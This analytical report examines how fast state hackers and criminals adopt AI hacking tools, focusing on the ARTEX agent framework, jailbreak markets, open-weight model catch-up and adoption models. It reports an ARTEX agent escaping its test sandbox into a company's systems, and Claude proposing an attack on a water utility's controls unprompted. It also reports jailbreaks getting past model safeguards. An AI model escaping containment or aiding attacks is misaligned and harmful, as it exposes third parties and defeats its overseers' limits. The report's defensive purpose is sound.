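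China's groups have the widest range of uses. SecurityWeek reports that one of them, Ravine Castle, used Gemini at every stage from gathering intelligence to spreading propaganda. China also has strong open-weight models and a large security industry to recruit from. One of the Changsha students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

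These cases don't show which country adopts AI fastest. Iran and North Korea stood out in February 2024, and Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups used Gemini more than any other country's state hackers. By 2026, Google's examples were mostly Chinese. Chinese groups may have greatly increased their use, or Google may have picked different examples. China also has many more hacking groups than Iran, so it would produce more cases even if each group were equally quick.

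Russia's timing is the hardest to establish. Google saw Russian groups use Gemini very little in 2024, and suggested that they might be avoiding Western services, running models themselves or using Russian ones. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing Russian hackers who had built much of their operation around Claude. Russian groups may have become more willing to use American AI, or they may have preferred Claude to Gemini from the start.

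### Whether states are quicker than criminals

Criminals and state hackers can be compared fairly directly in their use of Claude Code, because Anthropic caught both using it. In July 2025 it disrupted the criminal who had extorted at least 17 organisations, and about two months later it noticed the Chinese state group. Criminals also seem to have been first to use AI-written code, which they were showing off on forums in December 2022, and first to use an AI-built exploit for an unknown flaw. In the cases Google has seen, state hackers were first to use malware that queries a model. These differences are small and could easily be due to which attackers happened to get caught, so there is no good evidence that either group is consistently quicker.

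Anthropic argues that AI has given states and criminals the same abilities, so they now differ mainly in what they want. Some of its cases suggest this. In one, a lone French-speaking activist working with stolen access keys got inside at least 14 political and related organisations, which would once have taken a team. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, and state hackers may do their best work where Anthropic can't see it.

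It is also unclear whether state hackers are easier to observe than criminals. AI companies can spot them more easily in one respect, because investigators already know many of the groups and the computers they use, which isn't true of a new criminal with a new account. In early 2024, Microsoft was tracking 160 state groups but only 50 ransomware groups. Victims, however, are more likely to notice a ransomware gang, because it leaves a note demanding money, while a spy hopes to go unnoticed for years. Google's June 2026 report on the Chinese group UNC6508 described a campaign against North American research institutions that had already lasted several years.

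### Private models and classified evidence

Some state groups have been careless. MuddyWater asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption key, and those details helped Google disrupt the group's operations. A more careful group could run an open-weight model privately. UNC6508 partly did this. According to Gizmodo, it ran an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, which gave it free computing power and left less of a trail than a commercial service would have. The victims could still search their own systems for the model, but nobody outside the group could do that if the model ran on the group's own hardware.

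Governments must also have evidence they don't publish, since an intelligence agency watching a rival's hackers may learn exactly when they started using AI and has good reason to keep that secret. Almost all the published cases come from American companies and concern America's adversaries, so they reveal almost nothing about when American, British or Israeli agencies adopted these tools. Lawfare predicts that Western governments will stick to slow and quiet methods, because automation mostly helps attackers who don't mind being noticed. That reasoning is plausible for noisy mass attacks, but an agency could still use AI privately to find security flaws.

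Hidden use probably makes state hackers look slower to adopt AI than they were, by months for agents and perhaps by years for simpler tools. A group could have used GPT-J privately for basic text and code from June 2021, or Meta's much better Llama model from early 2023. For agents, hackers could not have used Claude Code before Anthropic released it, so even a hidden campaign could have started at most seven months before the one Anthropic found.

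A private model probably wouldn't have given a group much of a head start either. AISI estimated that open-weight models were then six to ten months behind closed ones at hacking, so an open model as good as the one Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February would have appeared between about August and December. To run a similar campaign much earlier, a state would have had to steal a strong model, develop one in secret, or take the time to build an agent around a weaker one.

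## How fast do attackers take up open AI hacking tools?

Attackers were using ARTEX, an open-source agent framework for security testing, within 36 days of its release in July 2026. By comparison, criminals took about five months to start using Claude Code in attacks. By late November, ARTEX's users included criminals and state-backed groups from China and North Korea. But ARTEX is the most visible of more than 150 such tools, and nobody has publicly linked most of the others to any attack.

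Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. ARTEX automates much of that job, from mapping a target's systems to copying out its data. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that the user supplies a target and an objective, a planner agent divides the objective into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with existing security tools. The agents record what they find in a shared graph, which the planner uses to choose the next step.

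ARTEX has no model of its own. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models users can connect to it. DeepSeek's cheap Flash models were the most common on the attackers' servers that investigators have examined.

Microsoft's analysts say the techniques aren't new either. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 had built its own framework around Claude Code, ten months before anyone could download ARTEX. So the 36 days measure how quickly attackers took up a free, ready-made version of something at least one group could already do. They may be a poor guide to how quickly attackers would adopt an entirely new ability.

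### From GitHub to an FBI alert

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 July | A developer called Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX on GitHub, a website for sharing code |
| August | Unnamed attackers use it to find leaked passwords and keys |
| September | Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, is using it; ARTEX wins a contest run by the Chinese company Baidu |
| Late September to early October | An unidentified attacker breaks into South Korean financial institutions |
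| 7 October | The security firm CrowdStrike reports the South Korean attacks |
| 8 October | The developer withdraws the code; an English translation appears the same day |
| 17 October | Vapor Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored group, begins a campaign against more than 200 organisations |
| 13 November | The FBI issues its alert |
| 25 November | Microsoft names six groups that use ARTEX |

*ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026) gives the exact release date. It also reports Microsoft's finding that unnamed attackers had used ARTEX since August to search GitHub for passwords and keys that programmers had left there by mistake. The attackers used the ones that still worked to get into victims' cloud accounts. One agent was copying out a victim's data five minutes after starting its search.

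Microsoft gives only the month of first use, so the delay could be as short as six days. The FBI also dates malicious use to "at least August", but its alert draws on companies' published reports, so it may not be independent confirmation.

Nobody has named the August victims. The earliest break-ins with a known place and an approximate date are those in South Korea. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates them to between late September and early October, about two months after ARTEX came out. The attacker probably wanted money and, according to the FBI, took personal information on about 67,000 people. Counting only attacks on identifiable victims would give a lag nearly twice as long as the 36 days.

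CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) came out 73 days after the release and a week or two after the break-ins it described. Microsoft published its account of the August activity on 5 November, between 66 and 96 days after that activity began. The delay in reporting the earliest known use was therefore longer than the lag between the release and that use. Anyone estimating that lag in mid-October would have put it at about two months, and would have had to shorten it three weeks later.

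Google's view of the threat also changed quickly. In September its analysts wrote that the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from prompting chatbots to using agents. By 30 October they had published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide to defending against break-ins that agents carry out at machine speed.

### Who used ARTEX, and how many organisations they got into

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names Storm-0940, Storm-3358, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Crystal Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. Markovic explains in *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) that Microsoft uses "Typhoon" for groups based in China and "Sleet" for groups tied to North Korea. Salt Typhoon is the best known of them because it had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by December 2024.

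CrowdStrike's Vapor Panda may not be a seventh group. It overlaps with a group that the security firm Trend Micro calls Earth Estries, which other researchers have linked to Salt Typhoon. Adding up different companies' lists could therefore count the same hackers twice.

The Vapor Panda campaign has the clearest figures. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes attacks on more than 200 organisations within 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telecommunications providers, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear power. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed attacker activity following break-ins at nine of the targets.

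That is a success rate of under 5%, although CrowdStrike may have missed some break-ins. Breaking into nine organisations in less than two weeks is still a good result for a spy, especially if a small team can work on all of them at once. The planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens (fragments of text) in a single intrusion, more than any team of people could have read. A human operator still directed the agents at important points.

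Storm-0940's campaign was larger, but its results are less clear. In *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026), Microsoft says the group had been breaking into organisations since September and sometimes went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Its victims included a backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers.

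The FBI says the ConnectWise breach "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' cloud environments, but Zorz describes the same number as attempted sign-ins. Her version fits better with Microsoft's statement that most of the group's targeting failed, so 2,250 is probably not a count of victims.

Criminals and unidentified attackers have used ARTEX less selectively. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) describe a dozen campaigns they were tracking at Wiz, Google's cloud-security company. They linked one of these, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The operator tried many ways into many companies at once, and at one company started with stolen code-repository passwords and gained control of a large part of its cloud systems.

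McCarthy and Ramati warn against treating all ARTEX activity as one campaign, because many unrelated people use the tool. If a dozen campaigns count as routine use by many attackers, the mass-use lag was at most four months. That definition is generous, because a dozen campaigns could be the work of a few dozen people, and they don't show whether the thousands of ordinary criminals on the forums have taken up the tool.

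They also report "explosive growth" in successful attacks by agents. Companies had disclosed twenty related incidents in about three weeks, compared with nine in Wiz's previous count, and requests for Wiz's incident responders had tripled. Publicity could explain some of this, because a company that has read about ARTEX is more likely to look for it in its records and announce what it finds. Wiz also sells protection against such attacks. But publicity alone probably wouldn't triple demand for incident responders, whom companies normally call when they think somebody has broken in.

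At least one ARTEX break-in had no attacker. A security researcher was using ARTEX to run hacking benchmarks when the agent escaped its isolated test environment and got into a sales application at WorkOS, which provides tools for software developers. The researcher deleted the data, and WorkOS began using ARTEX to test its own systems. Anyone who tracked incidents only by searching for traces of ARTEX would have counted this as an attack.

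It is also unclear how much skill the tool replaces. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations. Some users are careless, since many left their control panels open to the internet with the default password. But the users with the best-documented results are experienced state groups. ARTEX clearly lets skilled teams attack more targets, but there is less evidence that it turns beginners into effective hackers.

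### 8,427 control panels

Anyone who runs ARTEX has to host its console, a web page for controlling the agents. Every version displays the same small icon, so researchers can find exposed consoles by scanning the internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Intezer found 8,427 consoles in scans from 1 June to 24 November. Of these, 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the code.

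That leaves 831 from before the withdrawal. Fewer than 10 a week appeared in August, so nearly all of the 831 must have appeared in September and the first week of October.

| Period | New exposed consoles | Average or range per week |
|---|---|---|
| August | Under 50 | Fewer than 10 |
| 1 September to 7 October | About 780 | About 150 |
| 8 October to 24 November | 7,596 | 900 to 1,300 |

The figures in the middle row are estimates from subtraction, but even a large error in the August count would barely change them.

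Intezer counted internet addresses, not attackers, so one person who moved a console between three servers would appear three times. This could inflate the total a lot, because half the consoles were reachable for no more than about eight days. Many of the consoles also belonged to researchers and professional testers. But the count would miss careful attackers, who would keep their consoles behind a firewall where no scan could find them.

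TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of some 1,400 exposed copies, on roughly 140 servers, ran alongside other malicious tools. This gives only a partial idea of how many copies are malicious. Legitimate testers use some of the same tools, so some of these copies may not have belonged to criminals, and the remaining copies may not all have been harmless.

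The FBI's alert reports over 1,600 exposed consoles in early November, and Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reports 1,465 from a scan by the company Censys at about the same time. These figures are much lower than Intezer's because they count only the consoles online at one time, whereas Intezer counted every console that had appeared since June, including those that had since gone offline. Intezer's running total would have been about 5,000 by early November.

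The short lifespans explain the gap fairly well. If about 1,100 new consoles appear each week and stay online for ten days on average, roughly 1,600 are online at any moment. Intezer also found about 4,200 online during the last week of its data, but a week of scans catches more short-lived consoles than a single scan.

Copies on GitHub are a worse measure of spread. Google's researchers said that ARTEX had more than 12,000 forks (copies under other users' accounts) when the developer withdrew it. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) attributes the same figure to Wiz in October, but McCarthy and Ramati wrote of "hundreds of forks" in November. The FBI estimates that only 1,500 to 2,000 people had starred (bookmarked) the project within ten weeks. Popular projects normally have more stars than forks, so the 12,000 may include automated copies or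 others not made by ordinary users.

### Did withdrawing the code backfire?

New consoles became much more common after the withdrawal, and The Hacker News concludes that the result was the opposite of what the developer intended. But CrowdStrike had published its report only one day before the withdrawal, so either event, or neither, could have caused an increase in the following weeks.

The withdrawal could have encouraged people to save and repost code they thought was about to disappear. Someone put an English translation on GitHub that same day. Publicity could have had a larger effect, because criminals could learn from each report that a free tool had worked against banks or governments. It would also have led researchers and worried companies to set up consoles to study the tool.

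ARTEX was already spreading quickly before the news coverage and the takedown. Its average rate in September and early October was at least fifteen times the August rate, and it rose only another six to nine times after the withdrawal. With growth that fast, ARTEX could have reached 1,000 new consoles a week without either event. The Baidu contest in September may have contributed to the early growth, although the figures don't show whether the increase came before or after ARTEX won.

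Among consoles with a readable title, 80% used the Chinese version and 19% the English one. If the same shares hold for all 8,427 consoles, about 1,600 were English. Even if all of these appeared after the withdrawal, they would be only about a fifth of the 7,596 that did, so the English translation can't explain most of the later growth. Publicity still might, because people can read about a tool in Chinese, or read about it in English and install the Chinese version.

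Publicity seems to have done more than the withdrawal to spread the translation itself. By 24 November the translation had nearly 18,500 stars, about ten times the FBI's estimate for the original. On 20 November, users were making a new copy about every two minutes, or some 700 a day if that continued. People trying to save code from a takedown would have copied it in October. Those copying it in late November were more likely to be responding to the many reports about ARTEX, including the FBI's alert a week earlier.

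The withdrawal didn't stop ARTEX from spreading, but there is no good evidence that it sped up the spread. Daily console counts for September and early October would show whether the growth rate changed on 7 or 8 October. A comparison with a similar tool that stayed on GitHub would also help, because general publicity about AI hacking should have increased the use of both tools, while the withdrawal should mainly have affected ARTEX.

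The developer's decision might have made more difference in August, when fewer than 50 consoles were exposed. By October, other people had the code and could repost it. In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook said it owned ARTEX and began selling access to a commercial version, ARTEX Pro. Microsoft doesn't connect the company to the attacks.

### The other 153 frameworks

ARTEX is a poor guide to the typical tool, because investigators wrote about it after it had become popular with attackers. To estimate how quickly attackers take up open frameworks, a researcher would have to start with every framework released and see what happened to each.

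Miessler, who compiled the ledger of AI hacking incidents, has also built the Offsec Harness Index, which comes close to such a list. It covers open-source AI hacking frameworks that he could verify on GitHub, and links each known attack to a published report. On 18 November 2026 it had 154 frameworks. Attackers had used 14 of them in real operations, and seven of those were tied to confirmed breaches. The index lists 26 attacker groups.

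Of the 154 frameworks, 140 (91%) had no known attack. The typical framework therefore has no first-use lag to measure, and a list of lags for the other 14 would leave out every tool with no known attack. Anyone who picked a framework at random on its release day and predicted an attack within five weeks would probably have been wrong.

Some of the 140 must be new, and attackers may yet use them. Others may already have been used in attacks that nobody recognised. These frameworks run on the attacker's own server and often use the same standard tools as human hackers, so a victim's records may not show which framework the attacker used, if any. Miessler's warning about gaps and errors in his ledger applies to the index too.

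ARTEX is unusually easy to recognise. Its agents often label their own work, for example by putting "pentest" in the names of the accounts and files they create. Its console was open to the internet by default, and some operators left their logs where researchers could read them. Attackers could have adopted a framework that left fewer traces just as quickly without anyone finding out. After October, investigators were also looking for ARTEX, which made them more likely to find early cases.

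Three other well-known frameworks provide a rough comparison.

| Framework | Release | Earliest dated use in an attack | First-use lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | 26 July 2026 | August 2026 | 36 days at most |
| CyberStrikeAI | Late 2025 | January or February 2026 | A few months at most |
| HexStrike AI | Summer 2025 | By May 2026 | Under a year |
| PentAGI | Before June 2026 | Not established | Unknown |

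The network-intelligence firm Team Cymru linked CyberStrikeAI to a campaign against firewalls in early 2026. Later that year, Microsoft described an attack on an internet provider that also involved the tool, so more than one operator may have adopted it.

How quickly attackers took up HexStrike AI depends on what counts as use. In early September 2025, soon after the tool came out, Check Point reported that criminals were discussing how to use it against flaws in Citrix products disclosed the week before. Some claimed to have succeeded. If they had, the lag was weeks or less, but claims on forums aren't evidence of operational use. The attack on a Japanese technology firm that Google reported in May 2026 is better evidence, but Google didn't say when it happened, so it could have been months before the report.

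Even less evidence is available for PentAGI. Cisco Talos found more than 700 copies reachable on the internet, which suggests that the tool is popular but doesn't show that attackers use it. Intezer's figures for ARTEX suggest that such counts are a poor guide to when attacks began. In August 2026, attackers were already stealing data with ARTEX, but fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week, so the counts would have done little to distinguish it from a tool that attackers would ignore.

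## What makes attackers slow or quick to adopt?

For most criminals, the slow part seems to come after they get a model, when they have to find software that lets it act, learn to catch its mistakes, and make more money with it than they already do without it. Access is a bigger obstacle for the few models that developers hold back. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, about five to seven months passed before anyone could download a comparable model.

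### Getting hold of a model

Forum users put a lot of effort into getting around the safeguards of public AI models. For *Dark AI* (2026), the Russian security firm BI.ZONE studied more than 7,400 underground posts about AI, and over 77% were about this. Discussion surged in December 2025 and January 2026, which BI.ZONE attributes to the models that xAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI had released in November and December. If that's right, criminals start discussing how to misuse a new model within weeks of its release.

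Safeguards slow attackers down. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* reports that from late 2024, forum users complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and rarely lasted more than a week. The researchers, who are otherwise sceptical of AI companies' claims, call this compelling evidence that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI at scale.

People with a little money can get around the problem by buying access from criminal sellers. *Cybercrime in the age of AI*, a report by the security software company ThreatDown, examined shops that sell criminal AI. Most sold a jailbroken mainstream model or resold access to one, and some took the money and vanished. Dupont and colleagues quote a seller asking $80 for a Google account with an AI subscription that normally costs $250 a month.

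Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face advertised as free of safeguards. Publishers had added 611 of them in June, compared with 75 in July 2025. People downloaded these models 22 million times in 30 days, but that figure is a poor measure of criminal use, because many users want an uncensored model for fiction or pornography.

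Until recently, offline models were also much weaker than commercial ones. The forum users in *Vibercrime* found them slow and far less useful. Attackers therefore had to choose between a strong model that might refuse their requests or get them reported and a private one that did the job badly.

### From a model to a working attack

In 2023, somebody who wanted a chatbot's help with a program had to copy out the code, run it and paste any error message back. A coding agent does this by itself. *Vibercrime* explains that an agent needs a model trained to issue commands, such as writing a file, and separate software that carries out each command, returns the result and repeats the cycle. Criminals could use GPT-4 for almost two years before Anthropic released Claude Code. The missing software probably explains part of that wait, but not all of it, because models also improved a great deal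 in those two years.

The effect of skill is harder to assess. BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models and found that none could produce a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts were well designed, but important parts didn't work. Forums also offered frameworks that could plan a whole attack, but the attack was likely to fail if the operator couldn't interpret the results and start the next step.

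BI.ZONE concluded in June 2026 that even the most advanced models couldn't carry out an attack autonomously. Sysdig's report on JadePuffer contradicted that eight days later. However, a lack of skill still made the operator less likely to get paid.

AI can make up for missing knowledge, at least early in an attack. ThreatDown describes an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in early 2026 by somebody who knew nothing about industrial control systems. Without being asked, Claude recognised a control interface on the utility's network and recommended attacking it. This gave the attacker a more dangerous target, but the attempt to attack it failed.

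Unreliable output matters more to some attackers than to others. A scammer who sends 10,000 messages loses little if a chatbot spoils a hundred of them, but a spy who sets off an alarm can lose access that took months to get. Fraudsters and mass attackers will therefore probably accept unreliable AI before careful spies do. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 put up with Claude's invented results, but it was attacking many organisations at once.

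### What it costs, and who might be watching

Running the models costs little compared with what a successful attack can earn. In July 2026, AISI reported that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. At those rates, the 1.4 billion tokens that CrowdStrike counted in one ARTEX intrusion would cost about $1,200 with Opus and $17 with V4-Pro.

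More difficult work is also affordable. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built a working attack on Firefox for about $1,000 of computing. The model started from security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The extortionist who used Claude Code in 2025 sometimes demanded more than $500,000, so $1,000 would hardly have deterred him.

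Beginners are more sensitive to price. Many of the forum users in *Vibercrime* quickly reached their usage limits and looked for cheap accounts. Uncensored models cost between $6 and $990 a month, according to BI.ZONE. Human help can cost more than the software. One person quoted by Dupont and colleagues offered $120 an hour for advice on finding and setting up a suitable model.

Attackers also worry about being watched. In Dupont and colleagues' sample, experienced users agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic were helping the police, and warned others to remove anything confidential from their prompts, even folder names. They also distrusted criminal products, since a seller could build in a back door and take what his customers had stolen. But only 3.2% of the conversations were mainly about such risks, compared with 8.8% about whether AI was useful. So in the first half of 2025, doubts about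 AI's usefulness were probably holding back more criminals than fear of these risks.

### When the old methods still pay

A criminal who can already make a living has little reason to experiment. *Vibercrime* argues that programming is a fairly small part of most cybercrime, because ready-made scripts are easy to find. The harder and duller work is running servers, dealing with customers and getting the money out. A chatbot that writes better code therefore speeds up the programming, which wasn't holding the business back.

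The same study describes people who adopted AI because their old method was earning them less. They ran low-quality websites that made money from advertisements. Their income began to fall in 2024, as people asked chatbots instead of searching and Google began putting AI summaries above its results. Many responded by using AI to produce far more pages.

Something similar could happen in hacking. JadePuffer got in through weaknesses that had been public for at least five years. If companies fixed such weaknesses, some attackers would give up, but others would have a stronger reason to try AI that finds new ones. This isn't an argument against fixing old flaws, but it means attackers may have been slow to adopt new methods in the past partly because the old ones were easy.

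### Two theories of adoption

The sociologist Everett Rogers developed the theory of diffusion of innovations in the early 1960s. He argued that a few people try something new on their own, while most others wait until somebody they trust has succeeded with it. Dupont and colleagues list five qualities that speed adoption: a clear advantage over existing methods, a good fit with people's needs and values, simplicity, the chance to try it cheaply, and results that others can see.

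Successful gangs keep quiet, so other criminals have trouble seeing what works and imitating it. Diffusion theory therefore predicts that a few criminals will start early and the rest will follow slowly, until a seller turns the method into a product or a security firm's report shows that it works. Governments seldom share hacking methods with rivals, so states should imitate each other less than criminals do, although state hackers can read the same reports and download the same tools.

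In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a state's ability to adopt a major military innovation depends on how much money the innovation requires and how far an organisation must change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, so very few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap, but some long-established armed groups never took it up because it didn't fit how they worked.

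AI hacking currently looks cheap, so Horowitz's theory predicts that poor states can adopt it, and that how quickly attackers do so will depend on how they are organised. An agency that requires approval for every step would have to change its rules before it could let an AI agent act on its own in a network, while a team of contractors could start next week. The theory wasn't designed for criminal gangs, but it suggests that a lone hacker should adapt more easily than a large ransomware business with a specialist for each job. If the best attacks came to require huge amounts of computing, rich states would regain the advantage.

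The published cases loosely fit both theories, but they are too selective to show which predicts better. North Korean groups use ARTEX, so a small national budget evidently isn't much of an obstacle to adoption. China's groups have the widest range of uses, as one would expect of a country with many private hacking contractors.

### A thousand invented groups

In 1969, the marketing scholar Frank Bass put the idea of independent trial and imitation into an equation, which companies still use to forecast sales:

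new adopters per month = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

M is the number of potential adopters and N is the number who have adopted so far, so M − N have yet to adopt. In a given month, each remaining attacker has a chance p of adopting independently. Imitation increases that chance by q × N/M, where N/M is the share who have already adopted.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 criminal groups could use a new AI tool, that p is 1% a month and that q is 40% a month. At the start there is nobody to imitate, so only p applies, and the expected rate is 1% of 1,000, or ten groups a month. The first group should therefore adopt after about three days. Half should have adopted after ln(2 + q/p) ÷ (p + q) months, which is ln(42) ÷ 0.41, or about nine months.

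| Groups using the tool | Time since release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 days |
| 25 (Rogers called the first 2.5% "innovators") | 1.8 months |
| 160 (including his "early adopters") | 5.3 months |
| 500 | 9.1 months |
| 840 (everyone except his "laggards") | 13.1 months |

The number of groups affects how soon the first one adopts, while the strength of imitation affects how quickly the rest follow. If imitation were half as strong, at 20% a month, the first adopter would still appear after three days, but half the groups would not have adopted for almost fifteen months. If there were only 100 groups, the first adopter would take a month to appear, and half would still have adopted after nine months. The first-use lag can therefore shrink because more groups are trying, even if none has become more willing to adopt. A short first-use lag can be followed by either quick or slow spread.

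Real attackers are less uniform than those in the equation, where every group has the same chance of adopting the tool, all of them can get it, and none gives it up. Imitation in the equation also grows smoothly, whereas one good product could bring in hundreds of customers in a week.

### Swapping in a better model

A group whose framework accepts any model doesn't need to relearn everything when a better one comes out. It can get access to the new model and change a setting, as ARTEX's users already can.

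So the recorded lags may reflect the time attackers took to develop a new method rather than the time they need to adopt a new model. The extortionist who used Claude Code within about five months of its release was among the first to build a criminal business around an agent. Someone who already runs such a business could start using a new model on the day it comes out. The lag would then be hours if measured from that model's release, but years if measured from the arrival of the first agents.

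In the example of the thousand invented groups, if a much better model came out in the ninth month, the 500 groups already using the tool could all switch to it at about the same time. Mass use of the new model would then follow its first use almost immediately.

Swapping in a new model isn't always easy. *Vibercrime* notes that good prompts depend on the particular model and go out of date as models change. A new model may refuse requests that the old one accepted, or cost too much to run for days. A framework built for breaking into company networks also won't help someone clone voices. The published cases don't yet include a dated swap from one model to another, so the claim that attackers will switch almost immediately is a prediction. It seems fairly safe for abilities that an existing framework can use, such as finding flaws in software. Past delays are a better guide for anything that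 needs a new method.

### What restricting Mythos Preview did

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview mainly because of its ability to exploit flaws after finding them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and combine these into a complete attack. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was less clear.

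The restriction covered only one company's model. In its testing, AISI saw one of the largest jumps from Mythos Preview in April 2026 and another from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same month. Access then widened in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use a model of roughly this class |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Organisations that Anthropic had chosen |
| 9 June | Any customer, through Claude Fable 5 with safeguards |
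| Late August | Anyone who could run GLM-5.3 |
| November | Anyone who could run Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, but ThreatDown says the American government discovered a jailbreak and restricted exports of the model three days after its launch. Anthropic took it offline for everyone until 1 July. The jailbreak shows that general release with safeguards offers less protection than a short list of approved users, though it doesn't show that any attacker gained access.

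Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, Axios reported on 14 August in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. CAISI had reported that the safeguards on the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed it to help develop exploits.

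Whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the test. Barry puts GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier, which means January or February, before the announcement of Mythos Preview. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version that Anthropic launched alongside Fable 5. Open-weight models therefore took between five months, by Anthropic's own assessment of GLM-5.3, and seven months, if Kimi K3.1 Pro is counted as the first to catch up, to match Mythos Preview.

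The restriction may have delayed some attackers by less than five months, because an attacker can learn to use a framework with an ordinary model while waiting for a better one. Suppose that a gang with no experience of agents needed five months to learn. If it had started in April, it would have been ready in September whether or not Anthropic had restricted the model, because GLM-5.3 came out in August. A state group that already had a working framework in April would have lost the whole five months. Restricting access therefore delays the best-prepared attackers most, unless they can steal the model or jailbreak its public version. As more groups adopt frameworks, restrictions will delay more of them, because access will be all they are waiting for.

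There is little direct evidence of what attackers did with GLM-5.3. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who defends open models, wrote in early October that little had visibly changed more than a month after the weights came out. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. After that, a burst of disclosures known as "Black October" revealed critical flaws in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says he largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, somebody who can break into Firefox must still get people to visit a malicious website.

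Given the usual lags and reporting delays, a month was too short to support his original argument. October's disclosures don't refute it either, because they are reports of flaws, often made so that the vendor could fix them, and not reports of attacks with GLM-5.3. The ARTEX users who relied on DeepSeek's cheap Flash models evidently hadn't been waiting for a model like Mythos Preview.

### ThreatDown's six-month forecast

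In the summary of its July 2026 forecast, ThreatDown said that models as capable as Mythos Preview would probably reach criminal marketplaces within six months. The introduction said only that such a model "could be for sale" by the end of the year, a weaker claim that would be hard to prove wrong.

The forecast was right about access, and early. Criminals could download GLM-5.3 within about two months, or Kimi K3.1 Pro within about four if GLM-5.3 doesn't count. ThreatDown also cites a May forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that comparable Chinese models would be broadly available in six to twelve months. Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived at the early end of that range, and GLM-5.3 came before it.

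Evidence of GLM-5.3 sales is still lacking. Sales would be easy to miss, since the shops ThreatDown examined seldom built their own models, and a seller could offer GLM-5.3 under a new name without customers knowing. Some criminals would also have no need to buy it because, as ThreatDown points out, they can run a free model on their own computers instead of paying $50 a week for a chatbot. But the largest open models need far more hardware than a personal computer has, so the most likely customers are criminals who want one of those models but can't host it themselves.

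## Does the lag add usable warning time?

The lag gives usable warning to defenders who act on evaluation results and can finish preparing within a few months. Defenders who wait for a public report are too late to prepare for the attack it describes, and may have only weeks before many more attacks follow. The first report on ARTEX came at least five weeks after attackers started using the tool, and about a dozen campaigns were under way within seven weeks of the report.

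### The calculation

Defenders who start on the day of an evaluation finding have until attackers reach the level of harm they are worried about:

warning from evaluation = (evaluation to launch) + (launch to harmful use)

The level of use that causes harm could be a single attack or routine use by many attackers, so each release has at least two warning times. In the invented case of Models A and B, testers found the ability on 1 March, a gang first used it on 1 November, and dozens of gangs were using it by the following September. The warning time was eight months for first use and eighteen months for mass use.

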